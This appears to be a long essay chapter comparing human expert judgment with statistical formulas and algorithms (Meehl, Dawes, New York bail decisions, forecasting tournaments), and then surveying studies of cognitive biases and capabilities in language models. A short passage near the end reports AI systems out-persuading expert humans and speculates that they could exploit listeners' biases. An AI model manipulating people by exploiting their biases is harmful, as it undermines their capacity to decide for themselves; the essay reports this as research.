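Researchers can test human judgment directly by taking real decisions with known outcomes and checking whether a formula would have predicted those outcomes better than the people in charge. This helps measure how much people lose by reasoning as they do, which evolutionary arguments cannot do. Psychologists have made such comparisons since the 1950s, and economists later made them with the records of hundreds of thousands of criminal cases. People usually do no better than the formula and often do worse.

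### Meehl's question

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl asked how best to turn facts about a person into a prediction. Suppose a hospital wants to use a patient's test scores, history and interview notes to predict whether he will relapse. A clinician can consider the facts and give an opinion, or a clerk can put them into an equation fitted to data from earlier patients. Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared the two methods. In all but one, the equation was at least as accurate as the clinician.

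In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of an equation. They counted 64 that favoured the equation, 64 that were roughly tied and 8 that favoured the clinician. In a meta-analysis published in 2000, William Grove and four colleagues estimated that mechanical prediction was about 10 percent more accurate on average. If clinicians were right for 60 patients in 100, mechanical prediction would be right for about 66. The clinicians' experience made no difference, and they did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person. An interview adds information, which would not make an ideal reasoner's predictions worse, so the clinicians probably gave their impressions too much weight.

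Doctors who diagnose physical illness seem to do better against formulas. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concludes that formal rules are rarely superior to a doctor's judgment. Rules that missed fewer cases of a disease than doctors did generally also raised more false alarms, and no rule both missed fewer cases and ruled out the disease in more patients. The review covers only a few studies, but it shows that formulas do not outperform every kind of expert.

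When people predict less accurately than formulas, it is mainly because they combine information poorly. They are good at collecting it, and a formula that adds up an expert's smaller judgments can predict better than that expert's overall judgment.

### Dawes's crude formulas

An equation fitted to past cases has an advantage over a clinician because it contains the results of all those cases. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes removed this advantage by testing formulas whose weights did not come from the outcomes. The simplest formula counts every variable equally. The user converts each one to the number of standard deviations above or below average, then adds them up. In an invented example, one applicant to a graduate school scores +1.0 on an entrance test, +0.5 on grades and −0.2 on the quality of her college, for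 a total of 1.3. Another scores +0.2, +0.9 and +0.4, for a total of 1.5, so the formula favours the second applicant.

Dawes compared experts with several formulas on a set of tasks, including two real ones. In one, 29 clinicians had used a personality test to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. In the other, an admissions committee at the University of Oregon had rated students whom the faculty rated again some years later. The figures are correlations with the eventual outcome.

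| Method | Psychosis or neurosis | Later rating of students |
|---|---|---|
| The experts | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| A formula that imitates the experts | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Random weights, with each variable counting in the right direction | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Equal weights | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| The best-fitting weights | 0.46 | 0.54 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in outcomes that a prediction accounts for. The Oregon committee's predictions accounted for about 4 percent of the variation, equal weights for 23 percent, and the best possible weights for 29 percent. No weighting of those variables could therefore account for most of the difference between students. The comparison is also limited because the university had ratings only for students it had admitted. A student with poor grades who got in probably had some other strength, so nobody knows how well the formula would have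 sorted the whole pool of applicants.

Both traditions of research on judgment can cite Dawes's result in their support. Researchers in the heuristics-and-biases programme see it as evidence that trained professionals predict less accurately than simple addition. Gigerenzer's side sees it as a success for a heuristic, since equal weighting is the same idea as tallying, which does well in small samples because its variance is low. *Psychological AI* takes Gigerenzer's view and describes a method for predicting whether defendants will turn up in court. The method selects a few useful features, fits a regression and then rounds the weights, on the principle that giving up precision can improve a prediction.

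The two claims are compatible, because a good heuristic existed and the experts were not using it. The simulations suggested that simple rules leave little room for improvement on some tasks, but people who do worse than those rules can still improve. The experts' failure to match equal weighting is also part of the design shortfall, since anyone who can add could have followed the formula. Dawes still thought experts were necessary, because somebody has to know which variables matter and in which direction, and he thought people were good at that.

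### Bail decisions in New York

American police arrest more than 10 million people a year, and soon after each arrest a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. New York law requires judges to consider only whether the defendant would come back to court. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, working paper 2017, journal version 2018) compared judges with a machine-learning program on the records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The program used facts that the judges also had, such as the current charge and the criminal record, but not race. The researchers tested it on cases it had not learned from.

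Researchers could not simply count whether judges or the program were right more often, because when a judge jails someone, nobody finds out whether that person would have returned to court. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) calls this the selective labels problem, in which the data for judging a new system come from the decisions it is meant to improve. Judges also see things missing from the file. If they jail the defendants who seem drunk or hostile, those they release may be safer than their records suggest, and a program that knows only the records will misjudge the ones they jailed.

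Kleinberg and colleagues began with defendants whom judges had released, because their outcomes are known. Judges released 48.5 percent of the defendants whom the program placed in the riskiest 1 percent. Of those released, 56.3 percent failed to appear in court, and 62.7 percent were arrested for a new crime. These releases look like bad judgment, though the judges might have known the risk and thought jail too harsh.

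To test that explanation, the researchers used the fact that a defendant's judge depends on who happens to be working that day, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. If all judges correctly ranked defendants by risk and differed only in severity, a stricter judge would jail everyone a lenient one would, plus the riskiest of those the lenient one releases. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed more defendants than the most lenient fifth, and could have drawn all the additional ones from the riskiest 12 percent. Only about a third came from that group.

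The same comparison gives an estimate of the loss. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, stricter judges jailed an additional 13.0 percent of defendants and reduced missed court dates by 18.7 percent. Had they followed the program's ranking, they could have achieved the same reduction by jailing an additional 6.3 percent, or reduced missed court dates by 32.9 percent while jailing the same number. These figures can be calculated without guessing what jailed people would have done, because the program selects the additional defendants to jail from those whom lenient judges had released.

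The researchers also simulated a policy that replaced all the judges' decisions with the program's ranking. This meant releasing some people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers assumed that these people would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. In the simulation, missed court dates fell by 24.7 percent when the same share of defendants was released; alternatively, the city could have jailed 41.8 percent fewer people with no increase in missed court dates. The assumption is strong, but the results were broadly similar when the researchers allowed for a large influence from things only the judges could see. The simulated policy could also reduce racial disparities in jailing, and a separate dataset of 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties showed a similar pattern.

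A large percentage reduction can still affect few people. If 11 of every 100 people arrested are released and then fail to appear, cutting that number by 24.7 percent leaves about 8, so better predictions would have changed the outcome for fewer than 3 people in 100. The simulation also implies that about two in five of the people jailed could have waited at home without any increase in missed court dates. The average stay in a New York City jail was about two months.

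The program's main advantage was data rather than computing power. It was a set of decision trees that an ordinary computer can run, and its capacity is tiny compared with a brain's. But it had learned from hundreds of thousands of cases and their outcomes, far more than a judge could remember, and judges may never hear what happened to many of the people they released. Some of the gap between the judges and the program therefore reflects the judges' more limited chance to learn, and only the rest reflects a failure to reason well from what they knew.

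### Bias and inconsistency

People's judgments can be biased, meaning wrong in a consistent direction, and they can also be inconsistent. The squares of these two errors add up, as they do in a statistical model. If a judge's estimates of risk are 6 percentage points too high on average, and the errors vary around that average with a standard deviation of 8 points, the typical (root-mean-square) error is √(36 + 64), or 10 points. Removing the bias would reduce it to 8 points, and removing the inconsistency would reduce it to 6, so this judge would gain more from becoming consistent.

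Judges can disagree widely about the same case. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a survey in which 208 American federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 imaginary cases. The average sentence was 7.0 years, and two judges picked at random differed by an average of 3.8 years on the same case. Nobody knows the correct sentence, but if there is one, two judges who differ by 3.8 years must be wrong by at least 1.9 years on average. Some of the variation came from judges who were harsher in general than others, and an equally large part came from judges who were harsh about some kinds of case and mild about others.

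Individual experts are also inconsistent. When pathologists assessed the same biopsies twice, their two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.61. This inconsistency explains why, in Dawes's table, a formula that imitates the experts predicts better than the experts do. The formula applies an expert's usual policy, biases included, to every case without the expert's day-to-day variation.

Kleinberg and colleagues did the same with bail. They trained a second program to predict what judges would decide, and released defendants in order of their predicted likelihood of release. This "predicted judge" did much better than the real ones. When judges departed from their usual pattern, their decisions were worse on the whole, although economists often assume that such departures mean judges have noticed something that is not in the file. A judge's mood or a defendant's appearance may have been responsible,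 but the data are not enough to identify the cause.

The bail records also contain consistent errors. Drawing on the same research, Sunstein argued in 2019 that judges give too much weight to the current charge, treating high-risk people with minor charges as safe and low-risk people with serious charges as dangerous. This resembles the laboratory finding that people overweight whatever a problem makes prominent. But the success of the predicted judge implies that much of the loss came from inconsistency, which is not a cognitive bias. The AI risk writers were therefore right that professionals leave room for improvement, but the biases they list explain only part of it. A machine could remove much of the remaining error just by giving the same answer to the same case every time.

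### Exceptions that a formula misses

Meehl himself raised the classic objection to formulas. An equation may correctly predict that a professor goes to the cinema every week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore that week's prediction. People notice facts that no one thought to include as variables, and they might make up for their inconsistency by catching such exceptions.

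*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges who received an algorithm's recommendation on bail and could override it. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of the overrides were no better than chance. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm. They seem to have used relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to have reacted less to striking events.

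Most field studies therefore measure how much room there is to improve on typical professionals, and the best professionals may already achieve some of that improvement. The tasks are also narrow, with a single outcome to predict, variables that somebody has already chosen, and a long record of similar cases. A formula that beats a judge at predicting missed court dates cannot run a trial or think of a better alternative to jail. This narrowness severely limits the studies' use in an argument about general intelligence, since most of what people mean by intelligence lies outside such tasks.

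### How much the evidence can settle

Formulas that predict better than people are often still inaccurate. American courts have used COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, to assess more than a million people. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared it with 400 people recruited online, who read short descriptions of real defendants and guessed whether each would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62 percent of the time and COMPAS 65 percent. A formula with only two variables, age and number of previous convictions, was about as accurate as COMPAS.

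The untrained people, COMPAS and the two-variable formula may all be nearly as accurate as the available information allows, or they may all miss the same patterns. The same is true of the simple and complex methods that nearly tied on the 63 datasets. The Fragile Families Challenge, a much larger test, gave researchers ample opportunity to find such patterns.

The challenge used a study that had followed American families, most of them with unmarried parents, since the birth of a child around 2000. Matthew Salganik and colleagues, who reported the results in 2020, gave 160 teams data on 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables collected between the child's birth and age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. They saw the outcomes for half of the families and could use any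 method. Many used machine learning. The organisers then scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen.

The score was R², which is 0 for someone who predicts the average for everybody and 1 for perfect predictions. The best scores were about 0.2 for hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is √0.8, or 89 percent, of the error from always predicting the average. With an R² of 0.05, it is 97 percent. The best entries were only slightly better than an ordinary regression the organisers had fitted with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and a related measure of the child or family when the child was nine.

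Almost all the teams also made poor predictions for the same children. The size of an error depended much more on the family than on the method. This suggests that the winning teams had not found patterns the others missed, since such patterns should have let them succeed with some families where the rest failed.

This is strong evidence that cleverer analysis of those data would gain little, although it doesn't show that the children's lives were unpredictable in principle. About 2,100 families with known outcomes is a small sample for learning how thousands of variables interact. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Ian Lundberg and colleagues drew on long interviews with 40 of the families and divided prediction error into two parts. One comes from having too few cases to learn the pattern, and the other from differences between people who look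 identical in the data. More families would reduce the first part, but reducing the second would require new kinds of information, and some of the events that shape a child's grades at fifteen had not yet happened when the child was nine. They concluded that we should expect outcomes like these to remain hard to predict, even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

Richer records may help with other outcomes. Also in 2024, Germans Savcisens and colleagues described life2vec, a model trained on detailed registers covering millions of people in Denmark. It was more accurate than the methods they compared it with at predicting which adults would die within four years. Death may be easier to predict than a teenager's grades, because it often follows illness and the registers include diagnoses.

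### When experts can trust their intuition

Experts' records vary so much that psychologists have tried to work out which experts deserve trust. Kahneman, who had spent his career studying errors, and Gary Klein, who studied the skill of firefighters and nurses, wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together. According to Sotala's summary in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), they agreed that intuition becomes reliable only where the cues an expert can see have a stable relationship to what happens next, which they call high validity. The expert also needs long practice with quick, clear feedback.

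Klein describes a fire officer whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was too hot and too quiet for such a fire. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor then collapsed into a burning basement he had not known existed. He had seen enough kitchen fires to notice when one was unusual.

Bail judges have much worse conditions for learning, since they cannot find out what the people they jailed would have done. Feedback seems to matter even over a single session. Dressel and Farid told their participants after each answer whether it was right. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* repeated the experiment and again found people and algorithms about equal with feedback, but the algorithms' lead was much larger without it. A professional may therefore judge poorly because the job gives them nothing to learn from, and better records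 of outcomes would help such a person without any increase in intelligence.

At the other extreme, Kahneman and Klein judged long-term political forecasting to have practically no validity. Philip Tetlock had collected experts' predictions over many years and found them no better than those of newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein concluded that the task was impossible. To illustrate, they suggested that the twentieth century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody can say how.

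Their conclusion is plausible for a span of decades, but the experts' failure alone doesn't establish it, because experts and newspaper readers may both lack a method that would work.

### Sotala's case for better predictors

Sotala used this research to estimate how far an AI could surpass people. He treated intelligence as the ability to predict which actions will best serve a goal, so he took limits to prediction seriously as limits to intelligence. Small errors in a weather model grow as the forecast extends further ahead, and for many kinds of forecast, each extension requires exponentially more measurements. But he argued that the existence of these limits doesn't mean people are near them. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed better theory, which gave them reliable cues. So a task's validity depends partly on who is attempting it, and a more capable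 mind might find cues that people miss.

His main evidence that people fall short of the limit is that some people predict much better than others. In Tetlock's later forecasting tournament, volunteers gave probabilities for events such as whether Greece would leave the EU by a certain date. The score was the Brier score, which on a yes/no question is

2 × (1 − probability given to what actually happened)²

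averaged over all the forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.5. Sotala reports that in the first year the best participants, the "superforecasters", scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. Someone who gave 65 percent to the actual outcome every time would score about 0.25, and someone who gave 57 percent would score 0.37. By the end of the second year the superforecasters had reached 0.07, which corresponds to 81 percent. They were also more accurate 300 days ahead than other participants were at 100 days.

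The superforecasters had no special expertise in most of the subjects and had the same news as everyone else. The other participants therefore forecast much less accurately than the available information allowed, at least for events up to a year away. But this comparison is between humans, so it doesn't show how much better than a superforecaster anyone could be. The second-year score was only 0.07 from perfect, and part of that gap must be due to luck. Easier questions may also explain some of the improvement between the two years.

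Sotala argued from the limits of human working memory that a machine could go further. Klein had found that people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps, whereas an AI could follow thousands of variables at once and explore several lines of research in parallel. This would help most where many causes interact in a known way, as in aircraft design. It is less promising for predicting human lives, because teams in the Fragile Families Challenge had nearly 13,000 variables and predicted little better than a model that used four. Sotala himself noted that superforecasters probably did not consider vastly more factors than other people, so something other than the number of variables may matter most.

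He also asked whether greater intelligence stops bringing benefits near the top of the human range. A long study of gifted American children compared the highest and lowest quarters of the top 1 percent in ability. In the highest quarter, 7.5 percent later earned patents, against 3.8 percent in the lowest, and 3 percent gained tenure at a leading university, against 0.4 percent. Greater ability evidently still helped at this level. However, candidates compete for tenure, so a slight advantage in ability can produce a large difference in careers. Patents depend less on beating rivals, and the highest quarter was only about twice as likely to earn them.

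Sotala grew more cautious as he revised the paper. In his 2016 draft, he wrote that the limits of prediction hardly seemed to place a meaningful upper bound on what AI could do. The revised version omits that sentence and concludes only that the limits are real and that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence.

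## AI systems: bias and ability in machines

Sotala expected machines to outdo people by following more variables at once, and some earlier writers also expected them to reason without human biases. Researchers can now test capable machines for biases and compare their performance with people's. Language models, the neural networks behind modern chatbots, have many biases, only some of which resemble ours. Yet the best models match or outperform experts on several difficult tasks.

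### Two early expectations

In *Plenty of Room Above Us*, Muehlhauser expected machines that would run approximations of Bayesian decision networks. These networks are diagrams of causes, effects and payoffs that a computer can use to calculate which action has the highest expected value. Such a machine could not ignore a base rate in its diagram, because its program would apply Bayes' rule at every step.

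Engineers instead trained neural networks, largely on human writing. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022) reports that GPT-3, an early example, has 175 billion adjustable numbers, called parameters, and learned from hundreds of billions of words. Training adjusts the parameters until the network predicts text well, which doesn't require its answers to obey probability theory. Training can even reward mistakes, because if most people who write about a puzzle give the same wrong answer, that answer is the best prediction of what they will write next. Developers now add later stages of training that reward correct or helpful answers, but the judges of what is helpful are often people.

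The economist Robin Hanson writes that very smart AI will probably "still display many biases". *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes the passage, in which Hanson doubts that a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. People who believe in such an intelligence explosion cite human reasoning biases as support, he notes, but he replies that many of these biases are useful adaptations to social life and that people are bad mainly at tasks their ancestors did not need.

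The passage is a list of fifteen brief points, with no argument for this prediction. One possible argument is that every mind with limited resources needs shortcuts, so a machine designed from scratch would end up with some of ours. Another is that people would build machines by copying themselves. If machines had developed our shortcuts independently, that would be good evidence that the shortcuts are efficient. But a language model trained on human text may have picked up our biases from it, so their presence is weak evidence that they are useful.

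### GPT-3 and the textbook puzzles

Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 twelve short problems from psychology experiments. It answered six correctly, and the other six answers were common human mistakes. It answered that Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, and that the large and small hospitals were about equally likely to record days when over 60 percent of births were boys. It also gave the tempting wrong answer to all three questions in a test of whether people check their first thought. One question is how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. The tempting answer is 100 minutes, and the correct one is 5.

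GPT-3 passed the standard version of the Wason selection task, Yudkowsky's one example of how badly people reason. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule to check is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people turn over the A and the 4, although nothing on the back of the 4 could break the rule. GPT-3 correctly chose the A and the 7, but when the researchers listed the cards as 4, 7, A and K, it wrongly chose the A and the K. Probably its training data included the standard puzzle and its solution, and it could not work out the answer itself.

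GPT-3 failed in a similar way on a problem about a city where 15 percent of the cabs are blue and 85 percent are green. It correctly accounted for these proportions in the usual version of the problem. But when asked how likely it was that the cab in an accident had been black, it answered 20 percent, even though the city has no black cabs.

Memorized answers to familiar questions can make a model look more rational than it is if they are right, or more human than it is if they are wrong. To avoid this, Binz and Schulz also ran longer experiments with program-generated text. GPT-3 chose between gambles more than 13,000 times and did better than chance but worse than people. The researchers looked for six biases in these choices and found three, including a preference for certain gains over slightly better risky ones.

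### Whether abler models are less biased

Much larger tests followed. For *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) wrote 220 scenarios covering eight biases, used a program to vary the details, and collected more than 2.8 million answers from 45 models. Each model's average share of biased answers fell between 17.8 and 57.3 percent. Larger models were generally less biased, as in the Qwen2.5 family of seven models.

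| Parameters (billions) | Biased answers, averaged over eight biases |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57.3% |
| 1.5 | 54.4% |
| 3 | 40.5% |
| 7 | 38.9% |
| 14 | 33.7% |
| 32 | 30.6% |
| 72 | 30.6% |

The improvement stopped at 32 billion parameters. QwQ-32B, a model of that size trained to reason step by step, gave biased answers only 20 percent of the time, so at that point the training method seems to have mattered more than size.

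Some of the answers the study counted as biased may have been good ones. In one example, someone meets an electrician and a therapist, one in overalls and the other in dress trousers, and has to say which is the therapist. Knipper and colleagues count choosing the person in dress trousers as a bias. But electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do, so the clothes are evidence, and Bayes' rule favours that choice. The models scored worst on questions of this type, but the researchers' standard may be at fault, as with the hot hand.

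In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) also found that larger models were more rational overall. Their tests include several standard bias problems, but also questionnaires on which people rate their own habits, such as how much they enjoy thinking. A model's answers to these may reflect only how thoughtful people describe themselves in its training data.

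Greater ability reduces only some biases in AI models. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) separates questions about beliefs, which have a correct answer, from questions about preferences. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of ten belief questions rationally, and the more advanced Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten rationally. On six preference questions, more advanced models tended to answer more like humans. Anthropic's Claude 2 gave one typically human answer, and the later Claude 3 Opus gave four.

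In the first of two preference questions from Kahneman and Tversky, a person receives $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. In the second, the person receives $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Most people take the safe option in the first question and gamble in the second, even though in both questions the safe option leaves them with $1,500 and the gamble leaves them with either $1,000 or $2,000. Bini and colleagues suspect that advanced models came to answer more like people because developers trained them to produce answers that people prefer, though they did not test this. They also used well-known questions, so some of the models' improvement on questions about beliefs could come from memory.

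On unfamiliar logic problems, abler models did no better at all. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, started from a theory that people reason by keeping a few possibilities in mind and discarding those that seem not to fit new information. An example has two premises:

- Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack.
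- Sally has a king.

In earlier research, people were told that either Sally has a king and Mary has an ace, or John has a queen. When they were then told that Sally has a king, 60 percent concluded that Mary has an ace. Hearing about the king makes them think of the first possibility and drop the second, though Sally could hold a king while John holds a queen and Mary has no ace. Richardson and colleagues used a program to generate 383 problems on which a theory of human reasoning predicts such a mistake, set them in invented worlds, and gave them to 38 models. On average, the models gave logically correct answers 40.6 percent of the time. Their accuracy was unrelated to their general ability, as measured by users' votes on which of two models had answered better. But when the more able models went wrong, they more often made the mistake that the theory predicts for people, with a moderate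 correlation of 0.36 between ability and the share of errors that matched the prediction.

The result shows that a model can become much more useful to people and still commit a particular human fallacy. It doesn't show that more capable models are generally illogical, because these models date from 2025 or earlier and the researchers chose problems they expected to cause errors, much as Tversky and Kahneman did.

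### Newer models and unfamiliar questions

Later models avoid many of the textbook errors. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites a study by Imannezhad and colleagues in which 18.8 percent of GPT-5's judgments broke the conjunction rule, compared with 58.5 percent of people's. Jhang wrote new versions of the classic problems so that models could not have memorised them. In one, Tomasz spends his weekends watching birds, and GPT-6.1 Sol estimated a 2 percent chance that he both drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club.

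Jhang also tested whether several guesses are better than one. Vul and colleagues calculated that taking more mental samples improves people's judgments, with diminishing returns. But Jhang found that models made larger errors on probability problems when asked for extra estimates with weights, and their average error was 2.75 percentage points higher than when they gave several estimates without weights. A model writes all its estimates in one answer, and each depends on those before it, so they are not separate samples. Asking for a short worked calculation instead brought the error close to the minimum. The models evidently had the ability to solve such problems, but the form of the question determined whether they used it, as it does for people who see counts instead of percentages.

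Biases are easier to find when a model has to gather its own evidence. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) built 1,000 small fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 short documents and a question whose answer the researchers knew. To test anchoring, they gave ten models a page of search results on which one document supported the right answer and another supported a wrong one, then swapped the order of the two. Each model could take three actions before answering, either searching or opening a document. Nine of the ten models gave wrong answers more often when the misleading document came first, and the result for the tenth was uncertain because of missing data. The table gives the results for six of the models, from Anthropic and OpenAI.

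| Model | Rise in wrong answers (percentage points) | Trials in which the model chose no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 8% |

The strongest model from each company looks more biased than the smallest until we account for how often each model chose an answer (last column). Haiku 4.5 chose one in only about a third of the trials, so it had fewer chances to choose the wrong one. If it declined equally often in both orders, the misleading document swayed about 59 percent of the answers it gave, compared with about 27 percent for Opus 5. By the same calculation, Luna and Sol are close, at 56 and 49 percent.

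When Xiao and Yu supplied all the evidence at the start, they detected no effect of order in nine of the ten models. Most of the order effect therefore arose while the models were searching. Opus 5 never gave the wrong answer in the 58 trials in which it opened the document containing the right answer, but it gave the wrong answer in 43 percent of the 142 trials in which it didn't. Sol opened the document almost every time and still gave the wrong answer in 69 percent of those trials. Trusting the first result is a reasonable rule with a real search engine, which is designed to put the best page at the top. The experiment removed that pattern, as laboratory experiments on people often do.

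The same paper shows that a bias can be strong in one leading model and absent in another. Xiao and Yu had a user suggest a wrong hypothesis before the search began. Sol's accuracy fell by 42 points, mostly because its searches stopped finding the contrary evidence, while Opus 5's accuracy did not fall. If a model of similar ability can avoid the mistake, Sol's bias looks more like a design flaw, which different training might remove, than an unavoidable result of limited computing power.

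### Longer reasoning and bias

If biases came from hasty thinking, more thinking should reduce them. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this on seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, using thirty management decisions that covered six biases. Each decision had a neutral version and a version with something irrelevant added, such as an arbitrary number, and the models answered on a numbered scale. The bias score was

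s = k × (average answer with the addition − average answer without it) ÷ (number of options − 1)

where k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people. On an 11-point scale, for example, a score of 0.2 is a shift of two points.

Anchoring averaged +0.163, or about 1.6 points on that scale, and every model showed it. The framing effect averaged −0.336, so the models reacted to the wording in the opposite way from people. Loss aversion was also reversed in all seven models, although the five questions about it varied too much for a firm conclusion. Kraishan suggests that developers' efforts to make models rational may have overcorrected them. A model that reverses a human bias isn't simply copying people, but it is still biased.

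The models that reasoned at length before answering were no less biased than matching models that did not. On average they were more biased by 0.031, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Haiku 4.5's biases stayed about the same size when its reasoning increased from none to about 620 tokens (words or parts of words). If anchoring came from adjusting in steps and stopping early, as Lieder and colleagues proposed for people, the extra reasoning should have moved the answers further from the anchor.

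Kraishan used only five questions for each bias, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. No model averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on any question. But longer reasoning raises models' scores in mathematics and programming, so the same extra computation can greatly improve performance on one kind of task while barely changing bias on another.

### Go before and after AlphaGo

Go provides some of the best direct evidence that better-than-human performance is possible, because people had studied the game for many centuries before machines surpassed them. Both players can see the whole board, so missing information can't explain a bad move. In 1997 the best Go program needed an 11-stone head start to beat an 11-year-old. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, by four games to one.

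AlphaGo used a neural network to judge positions and suggest moves, and searched ahead from the most promising ones. The network's judgment is a kind of shortcut, learned from far more games than anyone could play in a lifetime. One version of AlphaGo ran on about 1,200 processors and 170 graphics chips. The stronger version that beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in 2017 ran on a single machine, so better software must explain part of the improvement, though training the network still took a great deal of computation. The software improved because the network got better at judging positions, without anyone having to list and remove the biases of human players.

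Shin and colleagues reported in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) that human Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared, and that this improvement was associated with more novel moves. The players' brains had not changed, so they had previously been playing worse than a human brain can.

The reason the players improved matters for the argument from bias. They may have learned new principles from the programs, which would mean their old methods were flawed. If they had avoided unusual moves out of respect for tradition, that flaw would resemble a bias. Or they may have memorised the programs' moves and so gained information that only a computer had been able to produce. Shin and colleagues leave this question open and have not established that novelty caused the better play.

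### Mathematics and persuasion

Progress in mathematics has been much faster. In July 2025, the research group Epoch AI published FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, and the best model at the time solved about 5 percent. According to QbitAI's report *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026 on a corrected version with 43 problems. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had replaced the original problems. Its corrections addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, so even specialists writing a test for machines had made many mistakes.

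A machine that scores highly on these problems shows a breadth across fields that few mathematicians, if any, could match. The score doesn't prove that the machine can do mathematics beyond human ability, because mathematicians wrote the problems and knew the answers. Such a machine resembles the imaginary one that avoids 20 biases, each of which somebody already avoids.

Freedom from cognitive bias is an unlikely explanation for most of this progress, because models from the same period still showed anchoring. More computation, more training on problems with checkable answers, and a memory for thousands of published theorems are likelier causes. Checking is especially powerful. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and it can recognise a correct solution. After 100 attempts, its chance of success is

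1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.994, or 99.4 percent.

A mathematician with the same chance of success on each attempt, but who needed a week for each, would take almost two years. The machine's only advantage in this invented example is speed.

Persuasion is a different kind of contest because the listener decides who wins. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reported that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A machine might be more persuasive because it knows more facts, replies faster, never gets tired or fits its arguments to the listener. It might also exploit the listener's biases, as Sotala predicted, and it could do so even with many biases of its own. We cannot tell from the size of the advantage alone which of these matters most.

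### Forecasting

Forecasting should be a good place to look for the effect of biases, since the superforecasters beat other people who had the same news. But questions about past events are a poor test for AI models, because the outcomes may be in their training data, and Jhang cites research that found limits to how well models can simulate ignorance of them. Forecasting tournaments avoid this problem if the models have to answer before the events happen.

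Artificial data avoid it too. Bini and colleagues showed models 40 values from a series and asked for the next ones. Each value followed the rule

next value = μ + ρ × current value + random shock

where μ is a constant and ρ measures how long the effect of a shock lasts. If μ is 0, ρ is 0.5 and the current value is 10, the best forecast is 5. People tend to expect more persistence than there is, so they might say 8. The smaller models made the same mistake, while their larger counterparts came close to the true persistence.

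This is a clear case in which a more capable model loses a human bias and forecasts better as a result, but the improvement may be small. If the best forecast is 5 and random shocks typically move the series by 10 units, someone who forecasts 8 has a typical error of √(100 + 9), or about 10.4, instead of 10. Correcting the bias reduces the error by only about 4 percent. With shocks of 1 unit, the typical error would fall from about 3.2 to 1.

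### ARC-AGI-3

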